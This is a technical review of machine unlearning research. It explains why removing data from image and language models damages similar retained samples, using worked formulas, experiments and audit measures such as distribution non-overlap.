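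The pattern recurred in most of their other image experiments. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they trained a vision transformer to sort faces into four classes by gender and smile, then deleted the people in one class who were labeled as neither young nor wearing glasses. After gradient ascent or DELETE, the model no longer assigned faces to that class, so accuracy was 0.00% on both the deleted faces and the rest of their class, but it stayed above 97% on the other three classes. When they deleted dogs from the mammals in TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, accuracy after DELETE was 39.45% on the other mammals and 99.47% on everything else.

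Cheng and colleagues found one clear exception when they repeated the fish experiment with a vision transformer. SCRUB reduced the transformer's accuracy on the aquarium fish to 1.93% but kept it at 99.98% on the other fish, compared with only 58.65% for the earlier network, ResNet-18. On test images of the other fish, the transformer's accuracy was about two points lower than the original model's. Changing the model was not enough by itself, since gradient ascent on the same transformer left accuracy on the other fish at only 16.41%. A forget set with close relatives in the retained data makes damage likely, but a suitable combination of model and method can apparently avoid most of it.

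### Harmless sentences about the same people

Cheng and colleagues also ran a test on text, in which the strict goal matters much less. ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written sentences about social groups, each labelled toxic or harmless. They relabelled the toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as harmless and trained RoBERTa, a language model, to classify the whole collection. The model then had to unlearn the relabelled sentences. The adjacent set consisted of the sentences about LGBTQ people that really were harmless.

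A model retrained without the mislabelled sentences classifies only 8.58% of them as harmless, because it has learned to recognise toxicity from sentences about other groups. It also correctly classifies 93.71% of the harmless sentences about LGBTQ people. In this case, retraining itself produces low accuracy on the forget set, measured against the wrong labels.

SalUn lowered the score on the forget set to 13.66%, slightly above the retrained model's, so it had not forgotten too much. But it classified only 60.80% of the harmless LGBTQ sentences correctly, 33 points below the retrained model. On sentences about everything else it scored 85.30%, seven points below the original model. A content filter with this damage would remove many more inoffensive posts about one minority. GDR did much better, scoring 20.54% on the forget set and 86.15% on the harmless LGBTQ sentences, so forgetting did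 not require a loss as large as SalUn's.

These results concern groups of actual training sentences. Research on models that generate text more often deals with topics or facts, and measures damage on questions or passages that may not have been in the training data. RippleBench, a benchmark published in 2025, is part of this work on "ripple effects". Dolgova and Stich point out that such studies look for side effects by comparing the unlearned model with the original. This comparison can show that removing one subject weakens performance on a related one, but retraining without the removed subject might have caused part of the same loss.

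### Changing the model instead of the request

In all the experiments so far, samples near the forget set differ from distant ones in ways other than position. They may be harder to classify or belong to rarer kinds. The ideal test would keep the data and the unlearning method the same and change only how much the model's knowledge of the forgotten data overlaps with its knowledge of the retained data. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to this test with language models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*.

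The experiment used six models of 254 million parameters each, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to be forgotten. Biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text. In each layer, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units were reserved for biology. During one phase of training, biology articles could change only this reserved part. The model processed a tenth of the other articles with that part switched off, so that it learned to work without it, and the remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. This phase covered the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, depending on the model.

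To check that the procedure had worked, Wybitul and colleagues then averaged the final-layer representations of each article and measured how far apart the topics were, using the entanglement score of Zhao and colleagues and two other measures of distance. By all three measures, biology moved further from the other topics as the special phase grew longer, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. As a control, they compared two sets of non-biology articles, which also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

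They applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- weighted gradient ascent, which raises the loss on biology, especially on words the model predicts confidently, and lowers it on the retained text;
- weight divergence regularization, which trains on the retained text while pushing the parameters away from their original values;
- RMU, which steers the model's internal activations on biology towards random directions and holds them in place on the retained text.

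Wybitul and colleagues compared the models once each one's loss on biology articles had risen by 0.4, which makes its perplexity on those articles about one and a half times as high. By then, the loss on retained topics had risen about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the most disentangled ones, under both weighted gradient ascent and RMU. Under weight divergence regularization, it had risen about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped.

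The fourfold improvement for RMU is small in absolute terms, because RMU did only about a hundredth as much harm to retained text as weight divergence regularization. The 20% model, one of the less disentangled ones, also did about as well under RMU as the most disentangled model. The evidence is clearest for weighted gradient ascent, where the three models with the longest special phase formed one group and the other three formed a distinctly worse one.

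This is the best evidence so far that overlap in the model helps to cause the damage rather than just occurring alongside it. The test does not perfectly isolate the effect of overlap because, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, changing the training procedure may change other properties of the model. One obvious candidate is where the model stores biology, since the special phase confines it to a few reserved parameters. That alone could make biology easier to remove without affecting the rest of the model, whether or not the representations overlap.

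The experiment also included three topics close to biology: medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The unlearning methods never trained on these articles, so nothing protected the models' performance on them, and it fell more than on the distant topics. More disentangled models again did better under weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularization, while the results for RMU were less clear. Wybitul and colleagues measured each drop by comparing the model with itself before unlearning. But a model trained without any biology articles would probably also be somewhat worse at predicting medical ones, and that part of the drop would not be damage by the standard of retraining.

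Finally, the measured damage is an average over thousands of held-out passages on a broad topic. It does not show whether the damage was far worse on a few articles, such as those on a rare genetic disease that the model had learned about mostly from biology.

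## Why damage spreads to similar samples

Samples share parameters in a trained model. An update that changes the model's output on a deleted photograph also changes its output on every other photograph that relies on the same parameters, and similar photographs rely on many of the same ones. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* gives this explanation for the damage. Dolgova and Stich expressed the idea in formulas, using models simple enough to solve exactly.

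### One deleted point

Linear regression describes each sample by a vector $x$ and predicts a number, the dot product of $x$ with the parameters $\theta$. The residual is the prediction minus the true value, and training minimises the sum of the squared residuals. Suppose a request covers one sample, $x_f$, and gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ raises the squared residual on it. Write $r^f_t$ for that residual after $t$ steps. The gradient of its square is $2r^f_t x_f$, so each step is

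$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 2\eta\, r^f_t\, x_f .$$

The parameters always move along $x_f$. For a retained sample $x_q$, the residual therefore changes by the dot product of $x_q$ with that step:

$$r^q_{t+1} = r^q_t + 2\eta\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle\, r^f_t .$$

The quantity $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$ is the overlap between the two samples. For vectors of length one it is the cosine of the angle between them. The deleted sample overlaps fully with itself, so its own residual grows by a factor of $1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2$ at every step. Adding up $T$ steps gives the total shift for the retained sample:

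$$r^q_T - r^q_0 = \frac{\langle x_q,x_f\rangle}{\|x_f\|^2}\Bigl[\bigl(1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2\bigr)^T-1\Bigr]\, r^f_0 .$$

Only the overlap differs from one retained sample to another.

Consider an example with vectors of length one, a step size of 0.05 and a starting residual of 0.5 on the deleted sample. That residual grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, or about 2.59 over ten steps, and reaches 1.30. The residual of a retained sample with an overlap of 0.9 shifts by $0.9\times1.59\times0.5\approx0.72$, while an overlap of 0.1 gives a shift of 0.08. The squared shifts are 0.51 and 0.006, an 81-fold difference.

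If 1% of the retained samples are near neighbours with an overlap of 0.9 and the rest have an overlap of 0.1, the mean squared shift is about 0.011. An evaluator who relied on that mean would underestimate each neighbour's squared shift by a factor of 45. Running gradient ascent for longer makes all the shifts larger but doesn't change their ratios. After 20 steps, the neighbour has shifted by 2.58, and its squared shift is still 81 times that of a sample with an overlap of 0.1. Stopping early therefore reduces the damage but doesn't spread it more evenly.

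A shift isn't always harmful. If the neighbour's residual was $-0.72$ to begin with, a shift of 0.72 makes its prediction exactly right. Dolgova and Stich therefore average over the random noise in the training values, which makes the helpful and harmful shifts nearly cancel and leaves a term that depends on the square. With $n$ training samples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, write $g=1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2$ for the growth factor per step. The expected squared loss on a retained sample then exceeds its value after retraining by approximately

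$$\sigma^2\left(\bigl(g^T-1\bigr)\,\frac{\langle x_q,x_f\rangle}{\|x_f\|^2}\right)^{2},$$

with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. In the example, the excess is about $2.06\sigma^2$ for the neighbour and $0.025\sigma^2$ for the distant sample. A training sample's expected squared loss is roughly $\sigma^2$ before unlearning, so the neighbour's loss about triples while the distant sample's rises by 2.5%.

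Dolgova and Stich checked the formula on synthetic data with 5,000 points and ten features, and the excess loss rose with the overlap as predicted. If that many points of length one are spread evenly over ten dimensions, retraining without $x_f$ raises the residual on $x_f$ only from 0.5 to about 0.501 and shifts the neighbour by about 0.001. Gradient ascent uses no information that would make it stop at 0.501, which is the simplest case of the missing targets problem.

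In the formula, an overlap of $-0.9$ moves the prediction as far as an overlap of 0.9, but the other way. A sample that points in the opposite direction from the deleted one is therefore at just as much risk as a similar one.

### Random labels

For random labelling, Dolgova and Stich use logistic regression, which converts the dot product, here called the logit, into a probability. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a logit of 4 means 98%. At every step, each deleted sample gets a new label by coin toss.

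The resulting updates are weighted sums of the deleted samples' vectors. Apart from weight decay, which slightly shrinks all the parameters at each step, the updates can change the model only within the span of the deleted data, meaning the set of all such weighted sums. What matters for a retained sample is therefore its projection onto that span, the part of it that the deleted samples can reproduce. Stack the deleted samples as the rows of a matrix $X_F$. The weights that best reproduce $x_q$ from them are

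$$\alpha_q = (X_FX_F^\top)^{-1}X_F\,x_q .$$

Without weight decay, the retained sample's logit after $T$ steps differs from its logit under the retrained model $\theta^r$ by

$$\langle\theta_T,x_q\rangle-\langle\theta^r,x_q\rangle=\alpha_q^\top\bigl(z^F_T-z^F_0\bigr),$$

where $z^F_0$ and $z^F_T$ list the deleted samples' logits before and after unlearning. In other words, the retained sample receives the same weighted mixture of the changes that unlearning made to the deleted ones.

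Suppose there is one deleted sample and random labels lower its logit from 4 to 1. The logit of a retained sample with an overlap of 0.9 falls by 2.7. If that logit also started at 4, the sample's probability falls from 98% to 79%. A retained sample with the same starting logit but an overlap of 0.1 has its logit fall by only 0.3, and its probability stays at nearly 98%.

Moderate similarity to several deleted samples can harm a retained sample more than close similarity to one. If two deleted samples are at right angles to each other and a retained sample has an overlap of 0.6 with each, both weights are 0.6. When both deleted logits fall by 3, the retained logit falls by 3.6, and the retained sample's probability drops to 60%. An audit that checks only the nearest deleted neighbour would rank this sample below the one with a single overlap of 0.9.

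The same weights, $\alpha_q$, determine how much a sample's output varies between runs, since the coin tosses differ each time. The variance of the discrepancy is $\alpha_q^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(z^F_T)\,\alpha_q$, so samples close to the deleted data can have less predictable outputs as well as larger average shifts. The effect of one unlearning run on these samples may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect of the next.

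If random labelling continues indefinitely with weight decay and suitably shrinking steps, the damage spreads beyond similar samples until, in the limit, the model gives every input a probability of 50%. This happens because the random labels average one half, so the updates pull the deleted samples' logits towards 0 while weight decay removes everything else the model has learned. Retraining would not have this effect. In practice, people stop after a few passes through the data, when the projection still largely determines which retained samples have changed.

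### Fine-tuning on the retained data

Many methods also train on the retained data to try to repair the damage. Dolgova and Stich analyse the best case, in which random labelling runs alongside training on every retained sample. As the number of steps goes to infinity and the weight decay then goes to zero, the expected logits on all retained training samples return to those of the retrained model.

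Unseen samples may still differ. If an unseen sample is a sum of a retained part $X_R^\top v_R$ and a deleted part $X_F^\top v_F$, where $v_R$ and $v_F$ are the weights, the logit that the unlearned model gives it in the limit is

$$\langle\theta^r,x_q\rangle-\langle\theta^r,X_F^\top v_F\rangle .$$

The subtracted term is whatever the retrained model would have predicted for the deleted part. Random labels have replaced that prediction with zero.

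For example, suppose one retained and one deleted sample both have length one and an overlap of 0.8. The retrained model gives the retained sample a logit of 4 and, because of the overlap, gives the deleted sample 3.2, although it never trained on the deleted sample. The unlearned model also gives the retained sample 4, but it gives the deleted one 0. For an unseen sample made of one-tenth of the retained vector and nine-tenths of the deleted one, the retrained model's logit is $0.1\times4+0.9\times3.2=3.28$, a probability of 96%, while the unlearned model's is $0.1\times4+0.9\times0=0.4$, or 60%. An evaluator who checked only retained training samples would find that the two models agree perfectly.

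Dolgova and Stich attribute the discrepancy to target mismatch, meaning that unlearning trains the model towards answers on the deleted samples that a retrained model would not give. If the target for the deleted sample in this example had been 3.2 instead of 0, the two models would have agreed on the unseen sample as well. *PURGE* (2026) similarly objects to training a model to spread its probability evenly over all classes, since a retrained model would not respond to deleted samples that way. The mismatch can be large. With 100 classes, random labels are correct 1% of the time, while the retrained model in the couch experiment recognised nearly half of the deleted couches.

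In practice, fine-tuning stops after a limited number of steps, so the guarantee for retained samples does not apply. The retained samples closest to a deleted one are also the slowest to recover. In a two-sample example with squared loss, a retained and a deleted sample have an overlap of 0.9 and both start with a score of 4. The model is trained in very small steps towards 4 for the retained sample and 0 for the deleted one. Because their vectors are nearly parallel, the quickest way to lower the deleted sample's score is to lower both. The retained score falls to about 2.4, then climbs back as training slowly separates the two. Getting back to 3.9 takes about 18 times as long as the fall to the lowest point. With an overlap of 0.1, the retained score never drops below 3.85.

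In the couch experiment, SalUn left accuracy on the retained couches well below its level after retraining, although SalUn also trains on the retained data. Random labelling also damaged accuracy on the retained couches, but not on the couch test images, where it averaged 50.2%, against 49.6% after retraining. This is the reverse of the theorem's limiting result, in which the retained samples recover and the unseen ones do not. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on fine-tuning to repair the damage, but it doesn't describe the models at the point where these runs stopped.

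### The gap when forgetting and retaining are combined

Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derived a more general formula for methods that combine forgetting and retaining in one objective. (They are a different team from the one that devised the ToW and entanglement scores, whose lead author is also called Zhao.) Their main case is GradDiff, which minimises

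$$\mathcal R(\theta)-\rho\,\mathcal F(\theta).$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the total loss on the retained data divided by $n$, plus a penalty on large parameters. $\mathcal F$ is the total loss on the forget set divided by $n$, and $\rho$ sets how strongly the method unlearns the forget set. NegGrad+ combines the two losses in the same way.

The original model minimises this objective at $\rho=-1$, where the forget data has full weight, and the retrained model minimises it at $\rho=0$. Any positive $\rho$ goes past retraining and penalises the model for predicting the forgotten samples correctly. GradDiff would therefore not reach the retrained model even with unlimited computing time.

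For linear regression, Zhao and colleagues calculate exactly how far it misses. Let $X_r$ and $X_f$ hold the retained and forgotten samples as rows, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty. The matrix

$$H_r=\tfrac1n X_r^\top X_r+\lambda I$$

measures how firmly the retained data and the penalty fix the parameters in each direction. Two leverage matrices follow from it:

$$K_{ff}=X_fH_r^{-1}X_f^\top,\qquad K_{rf}=X_rH_r^{-1}X_f^\top .$$

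The first is forget self-leverage. Its diagonal entries are large for forgotten samples that are unusual given the retained data. The second is retain cross-leverage, which measures how strongly a change aimed at each forgotten sample carries over to each retained one. If $e_f$ lists the retrained model's residuals on the forget set, the difference between the GradDiff and retrained predictions on the retained data is

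$$X_r\bigl(\theta^{\rho}-\theta^r\bigr)=\frac{\rho}{n}\,K_{rf}\Bigl(I-\frac{\rho}{n}K_{ff}\Bigr)^{-1}e_f .$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the retrained model's errors on the forgotten samples, amplifies them through self-leverage and passes them on to the retained samples through cross-leverage. It holds as long as $\rho$ is less than $n$ divided by the largest eigenvalue of $K_{ff}$. Beyond that limit, the objective has no minimum.

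The errors and the amplification are the same for every retained sample, but each sample has its own row of $K_{rf}$. For sample $i$, this row is $x_i^\top H_r^{-1}X_f^\top$. It measures the sample's overlap with the forgotten data, with $H_r^{-1}$ giving more weight to directions in which the retained data provides little evidence.

That weighting can reverse a ranking by plain overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 training samples with two features, and the penalty is 0.001. The sample to be deleted is $(0.8,0.6)$. Of the others, 990 have only the common feature, $(1,0)$, and nine have only the rare one, $(0,1)$. The common samples overlap more with the deleted sample, at 0.8 against 0.6, but their cross-leverage is only 0.81, compared with 60 for the rare samples. If the retrained model's residual on the deleted sample is 0.5, GradDiff with $\rho=1$ shifts the rare samples by 0.031 and the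 common ones by 0.0004.

With $\rho=20$, the shift for the rare samples is 2.25, about 72 times as large, because self-leverage amplifies the change as $\rho$ approaches its limit of about 27. Rare retained samples are a concern both because the model needs to memorize them and because few other samples constrain the relevant parameters.

Nobody needs to retrain to calculate any of this. The leverage matrices depend only on the data and the penalty, and the retrained model's residuals follow from those of the original model, $e_f^{\text{orig}}$:

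$$e_f=\Bigl(I+\frac1n K_{ff}\Bigr)e_f^{\text{orig}} .$$

An auditor could therefore predict the shift for each retained sample before running the unlearning method, and could reject a value of $\rho$ that would harm some of them too much. Retraining also tends to shift the samples with high cross-leverage, because it changes the original model's predictions on the retained data by $\frac1nK_{rf}e_f^{\text{orig}}$, so high cross-leverage alone is not evidence of damage. In the example, retraining shifts the rare samples by 0.029, and GradDiff with $\rho=1$ shifts them by another 0.031 in the same direction.

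Several other methods lead to similar formulas. NPO and SimNPO, which are common for language models, push less on samples that the model already predicts badly, so their formulas include a weight for each forgotten sample. Gradient ascent without a retain term gives plain dot products, without $H_r^{-1}$, which agrees with Dolgova and Stich's result for a single point. A Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss to move directly to the estimated minimum, has a gap of zero in linear regression.

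### Tests on image classifiers

A neural network is not linear, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it as linear near the retrained model. They replace each sample's vector with the gradients of the network's outputs, which measure how the outputs respond to small changes in each parameter. They also replace $H_r$ with an estimate of the loss's curvature on the retained data.

They tested the approximation on a small network trained on 4,000 MNIST digits, and on a similar network that classified CIFAR-10 images using features from a larger, frozen model. The forget set was either 200 random images or a whole class. On 256 retained images, they compared the predicted changes in the network's logits with the actual changes. The table shows their results for GradDiff, averaged over ten runs. A relative error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and predicting no change would score 1.

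| Dataset | Forget set | Correlation, leverage | Correlation, plain dot products | Relative error, leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| MNIST | One class | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | One class | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Leverage predicts the pattern of changes well, and better than plain dot products in every case. It is much worse at predicting the size of the changes, particularly for random forget sets.

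The test conditions also strongly favoured the formula. Zhao and colleagues found the GradDiff solution by starting from the retrained model and using a small $\rho$, so the solution lay within 0.005 of the retrained parameters. In practice, unlearning has to start from the original model, which on MNIST was on average between 3 and 4 units away. When Zhao and colleagues started there in one MNIST run, with the same $\rho$, GradDiff settled at a different solution, where the formula's predictions for the forgotten images had almost no correlation with the actual changes. The formula is therefore accurate near the retrained model, but an ordinary unlearning run may never get that close.

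The exact linear result for the Newton step can be misleading. In a separate MNIST experiment that started from the original model and deleted a whole class, the Newton step's logits on the retained images differed from those of retraining by 0.47 (root mean square), although the linear theory predicts no gap. The difference for GradDiff was only 0.03, partly because $\rho$ averaged just 0.0007, which makes GradDiff little more than fine-tuning on the retained data.

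The same experiment showed that leverage is only part of the explanation. Compared with random forget sets, deleting a class made the overall size of the cross-leverage matrix 1.3 times as large, but it made the retrained model's errors on the forget set 4.6 times as large. A model trained without sevens will get every seven wrong, and GradDiff passes those large errors on to whichever retained digits share the relevant parameters.

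### Tests on a language model

The full calculation is too large for language models, so Zhao and colleagues used a rough version on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They first trained the model on TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They then measured gradients for a small add-on of 5.6 million parameters and simplified the curvature. For each of 400 retained test questions, they added up its estimated leverage with all the forgotten answers. They made these calculations before any unlearning.

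The table compares this score with how far the unlearned model's loss on each question is from the retrained model's. The last column shows the rank correlation for a much simpler score, either the original model's loss on the question or the size of its gradient. Zhao and colleagues report the difference between the two correlations, so that column is calculated by subtraction. All results are averages over three runs.

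| Method | Forgotten answers | Rank correlation, leverage | Rank correlation, simple score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 40 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 40 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| GradDiff | 200 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| NPO | 200 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| SimNPO | 200 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The leverage score is far better than chance. The quarter of questions with the highest scores had gaps 1.3 to 3.7 times as large as the quarter with the lowest. But the simple score did better in four of the five cases, even though it doesn't depend on which answers the model has to forget. Questions that are hard for the model, or that strongly affect its parameters, may be fragile under almost any update. This experiment therefore provides little evidence that resemblance to the forget set determines which questions are damaged. An auditor could reasonably use the simple score as a first screen, since it takes far less work.

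Dolgova and Stich's single gradient-ascent step on a copy of the original model is a more direct check, since it needs neither curvature nor retraining. It measures real changes in the network, but only for one method and one step.

### How far the theory reaches

These results depend on the features staying fixed or nearly fixed, but unlearning a deep network can change them. Overlap still seems to matter in such networks. In the language models of Wybitul and colleagues, weighted gradient ascent on biology raised the loss on neighbouring subjects such as medicine about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the disentangled ones. This supports the direction of the effect but does not test the formulas.

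The random-label results also depend on the assumption that the original and retrained models give every retained sample exactly the same logit, so any change in a retained sample's logit counts as a departure from retraining. Zhao and colleagues do not make this assumption. In their formulas, retraining changes the retained predictions, and in a real network it may change some of them considerably.

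For exact agreement to be possible in general, the model needs at least as many features as training samples. A deep network can have enough parameters to meet this condition, but the internal representations that researchers use to measure similarity usually have too few dimensions. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, for instance, each of the 40,000 training images is represented by 512 numbers. The forget set contains 5,000 random images, enough to span all 512 dimensions. Every retained image would then lie entirely within the span of the deleted data, so the length of its projection would not indicate its risk. The projection result is most useful when the forget set is small or consists of closely related samples, such as half the couches in a dataset.

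The predictions also depend on the choice of representation. In a locally linear network, the theoretically correct measure compares two samples' gradients, adjusted for curvature. Researchers mostly use the angle between representations near the final layer because computing it takes a single pass through the network. The two measures can disagree, as the example with common and rare features shows.

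For language models the choice is even less obvious. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should LLMs Forget* that retained samples closer to the forget set in representation space lost more ROUGE-L, a measure of the overlap between a generated answer and the reference text. This agrees with Dolgova and Stich's prediction. But they also found that unlearning mainly changed the model's predictions for the few words that express the forgotten fact, such as *Carrie* in an answer about Stephen King's first novel. A representation averaged over a whole passage may reflect its general topic more than those words.

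Similar wording can matter more than a similar subject. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier work in which unlearning most affected questions with the same grammatical form as the forgotten ones. If a model is made to forget when the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi was born, its answer to when Donald Trump was born may be at greater risk than its answers to questions about other Italian historians of the period. An auditor who chose retained samples by subject would miss the question about Trump.

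## Telling damage from ordinary retraining differences

An auditor who finds that a model's output on a retained sample has changed still has to decide whether the change is damage or an ordinary retraining difference. Suppose a model labels a retained photograph correctly before and after unlearning, but its confidence in that label falls from 0.98 to 0.90. If models retrained without the forget set have confidence between 0.85 and 0.95, correct deletion would have had much the same effect. If their confidence is between 0.97 and 0.99, the unlearning method probably caused the drop.

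### Choosing a reference

The original model is the easiest reference to use, because it already exists and the comparison takes one pass through the data. It also suits anyone who relied on the old system, such as a hospital that has checked a model's answers on certain scans and wants to know which of them have changed, whatever the cause. But correct deletion changes retained outputs too. In the linear case that Zhao and colleagues solve in *Loss is Not Behavior*, retraining shifts the retained predictions by $\frac1nK_{rf}e_f^{\text{orig}}$, which is generally not zero. An auditor who uses the original model will count this shift as damage. The comparison can also hide damage. In Ha and colleagues' experiment, SalUn did better than the original model on the images nearest the deleted class, but much worse than the retrained model.

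A single retrained model shows what deletion should have done, and it is often enough for checking accuracy on retained training images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Xiao and colleagues, retrained models classified 100.00% of the retained images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.01 points. If an unlearned model gets one of those images wrong, a retrained model would almost certainly have got it right. Confidence varies more between retraining runs. One retrained model may classify an unusual photograph with a confidence of 0.97 and another with 0.80, so an auditor with only one retrained model cannot tell whether an unlearned model's confidence of 0.85 is low.

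Retraining many models shows how much each output normally varies between runs. The formal goal of unlearning is also to reproduce a distribution of models rather than one particular model, so a set of retrained models is the best reference for a claim that unlearning damaged a given sample. However, producing that set takes a lot of compute, and unlearning exists to avoid retraining even once.

### Distribution non-overlap

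Xiao and colleagues built the comparison with many retrained models into distribution non-overlap (DNO), which they introduced along with SALA, a method for reducing it. They reduce the model's output on each sample to one number, $s$. For a classifier, this is the log-odds of the correct label, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and for a language model it is the loss per token. They then estimate how $s$ varies over many runs:

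- $P_r$ is its distribution after unlearning when the sample is in the retain set, and $Q_{\text{in}}$ is the matching distribution for retraining with the sample.
- $P_f$ is its distribution after unlearning when the sample is in the forget set, and $Q_{\text{out}}$ is the matching distribution for retraining without the sample.

The area that two such curves share is the integral of whichever is lower at each point. DNO subtracts this area from 1 for each pair, averages the two results and then averages over all samples:

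$$\mathrm{DNO}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\tfrac12\left[\Bigl(1-\int\min(P_r,Q_{\text{in}})\,ds\Bigr)+\Bigl(1-\int\min(P_f,Q_{\text{out}})\,ds\Bigr)\right].$$

The non-overlap is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For two normal curves with the same spread, it is 0.38 when their centres are one standard deviation apart, 0.68 at two and 0.87 at three.

The estimate for CIFAR-10 comes from 64 unlearning tasks. In each task, 60% of the training images are in the retain set, 20% are in the forget set, and 20% are held out, so an image is in the retain set in about 38 tasks and in the forget set in about 13. The estimates for ImageNet (1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes) and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia text) come from only 16 tasks each. Those tasks split the data roughly into thirds, which gives about five observations of a sample in each role.

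Because the forget set changes from task to task, $Q_{\text{in}}$ describes retraining after many different deletions. This suits a general test of a method, but is less suitable for judging one request, such as deleting half the couches, because retraining without those particular couches may shift the remaining ones in a way that random deletions rarely do.

### High agreement on averages, low overlap on samples

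The table gives results for nine of the 12 existing methods that Xiao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, ordered by Tug-of-War score (ToW), where 1 is best. SEMU limits its updates to a few directions found in the gradients of the forget set. RUM splits the forget set into groups and unlearns them with different methods. The last column is calculated from the DNO score, as explained below.

| Method | Retain accuracy (%) | ToW | DNO | Least possible non-overlap on retained samples |
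|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100.00 | 1.00 | 0.065 | 0 |
| SEMU | 99.82 | 0.96 | 0.739 | 0.48 |
| SalUn | 98.61 | 0.95 | 0.901 | 0.80 |
| RUM | 96.89 | 0.94 | 0.783 | 0.57 |
| SCRUB | 95.74 | 0.92 | 0.364 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.84 | 0.90 | 0.339 | 0 |
| Random labels | 98.08 | 0.87 | 0.688 | 0.38 |
| Influence update | 93.52 | 0.86 | 0.398 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 95.13 | 0.80 | 0.623 | 0.25 |
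| Fisher forgetting | 80.83 | 0.57 | 0.895 | 0.79 |

SalUn scores 0.95 on ToW, close to a perfect match with retraining, but 0.90 on DNO, where retraining scores 0.065. The three methods with the best ToW scores are among the four with the worst DNO scores. On ImageNet, SalUn again scores 0.95 on ToW, and 0.93 on DNO. The gap is much smaller for the language model trained on WikiText-103, where SalUn's DNO is 0.30 and the other four existing methods score between 0.24 and 0.28.

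Tuning explains part of the pattern, because Xiao and colleagues chose each existing method's settings mainly for a high ToW. Settings chosen for a low DNO might have done better on that measure, but they probably would not have helped SalUn much, because its DNO averaged 0.91 across five learning rates, with a standard deviation of only 0.04.

The retraining score of 0.065 is a floor, since even correct deletion does not score zero when the curves come from a limited number of runs. The floors for the other two datasets, 0.028 for ImageNet and 0.018 for WikiText-103, look too low for independent groups of five retraining runs, because normal curves fitted to two such groups typically have a non-overlap of more than 0.2 by chance. The published floors probably come from larger groups or from groups that share runs. Chance variation matters little for a score of 0.93, but it may account for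 a difference of a few hundredths between two methods on these datasets.

### Changed outputs and wrong answers

A high DNO could in principle come entirely from the forgotten samples, so the retained part has to be worked out separately. Write $a$ for the average non-overlap on retained samples and $b$ for the average on forgotten ones. DNO is $(a+b)/2$, and $b$ cannot exceed 1. For SalUn on CIFAR-10,

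$$a = 2\times0.9009-b \;\ge\; 2\times0.9009-1 \approx 0.80 .$$

So SalUn's output distributions on retained samples overlap with those of retraining by at most a fifth on average. At least 60% of the samples must have a non-overlap above 0.5, because with fewer, the average could not reach 0.80 even if every one of those samples scored 1. SalUn has therefore altered the outputs for most retained images, whereas in sample-level over-unlearning a few are damaged much more than the rest.

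Most of these altered outputs are still correct. SalUn's retain accuracy is 98.61%, so it misclassifies about 417 of the 30,000 retained images in a task. Retraining would have classified nearly all of those correctly, so the damage is real, but it affects far fewer images than the non-overlap does.

Once the two curves have separated, DNO barely distinguishes a harmless change from a serious one. Suppose retrained models give an image log-odds of 9 on average, unlearned models give it 7, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The centres are four standard deviations apart and the non-overlap is 0.95. But the confidence has only fallen from 0.9999 to 0.9991, which would affect almost no use of the model. If the unlearned models gave log-odds of −1 on average instead, the non-overlap would be practically 1 and they would usually get the image wrong. Like KLoM, DNO also does not show whether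 the model has become more or less confident.

The clearest evidence comes from a smaller forget set, 10% of the data, where SalUn's retain accuracy was 100.00%, the same as for retraining, but its DNO was 0.76. The same calculation gives a non-overlap of at least 0.52 on retained samples, even though SalUn classified practically all of them correctly. This result rests on only eight runs, so the figure is rough.

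Xiao and colleagues connect DNO with one harm, which concerns the forgotten samples. An attacker who knew the unlearning method could tell SalUn's forgotten images from unseen ones 92% of the time. For retained samples, an auditor needs a separate measure of harm, such as wrong answers or a loss of confidence large enough to change a decision.

### False alarms

DNO averages over all samples, so an auditor who wants to identify the damaged ones has to test each sample separately. With tens of thousands of tests, some undamaged samples will fail by chance.

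Suppose the auditor has trained enough models to know the band that contains the central 95% of each sample's outputs after retraining, and the unlearning method is perfect, so the unlearned model is like one more retrained model. Each sample then has a 5% chance of falling outside its band. With 50,000 samples, the auditor will flag about 2,500 undamaged ones. If a less perfect method badly damages 100 samples, the auditor will flag about 2,595, and 96% of those will still be false alarms.

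The problem is worse with few retrained models. If the band runs from the lowest to the highest output among $n$ retrained models, the output of another retrained model falls outside it with probability $2/(n+1)$. For ten models that is 18%, or about 9,100 samples in 50,000. Reducing the rate to 5% takes 39 models.

The auditor can reduce the false alarms by repeating the unlearning and flagging only samples that fall outside their bands in every run. Two independent runs leave about 125 false alarms, and three leave about six. However, the runs are independent only if each starts from a different original model. Unlearned copies of a single model all share the random variation from its training, and a deterministic method such as SSD gives the same result every time it runs on that model.

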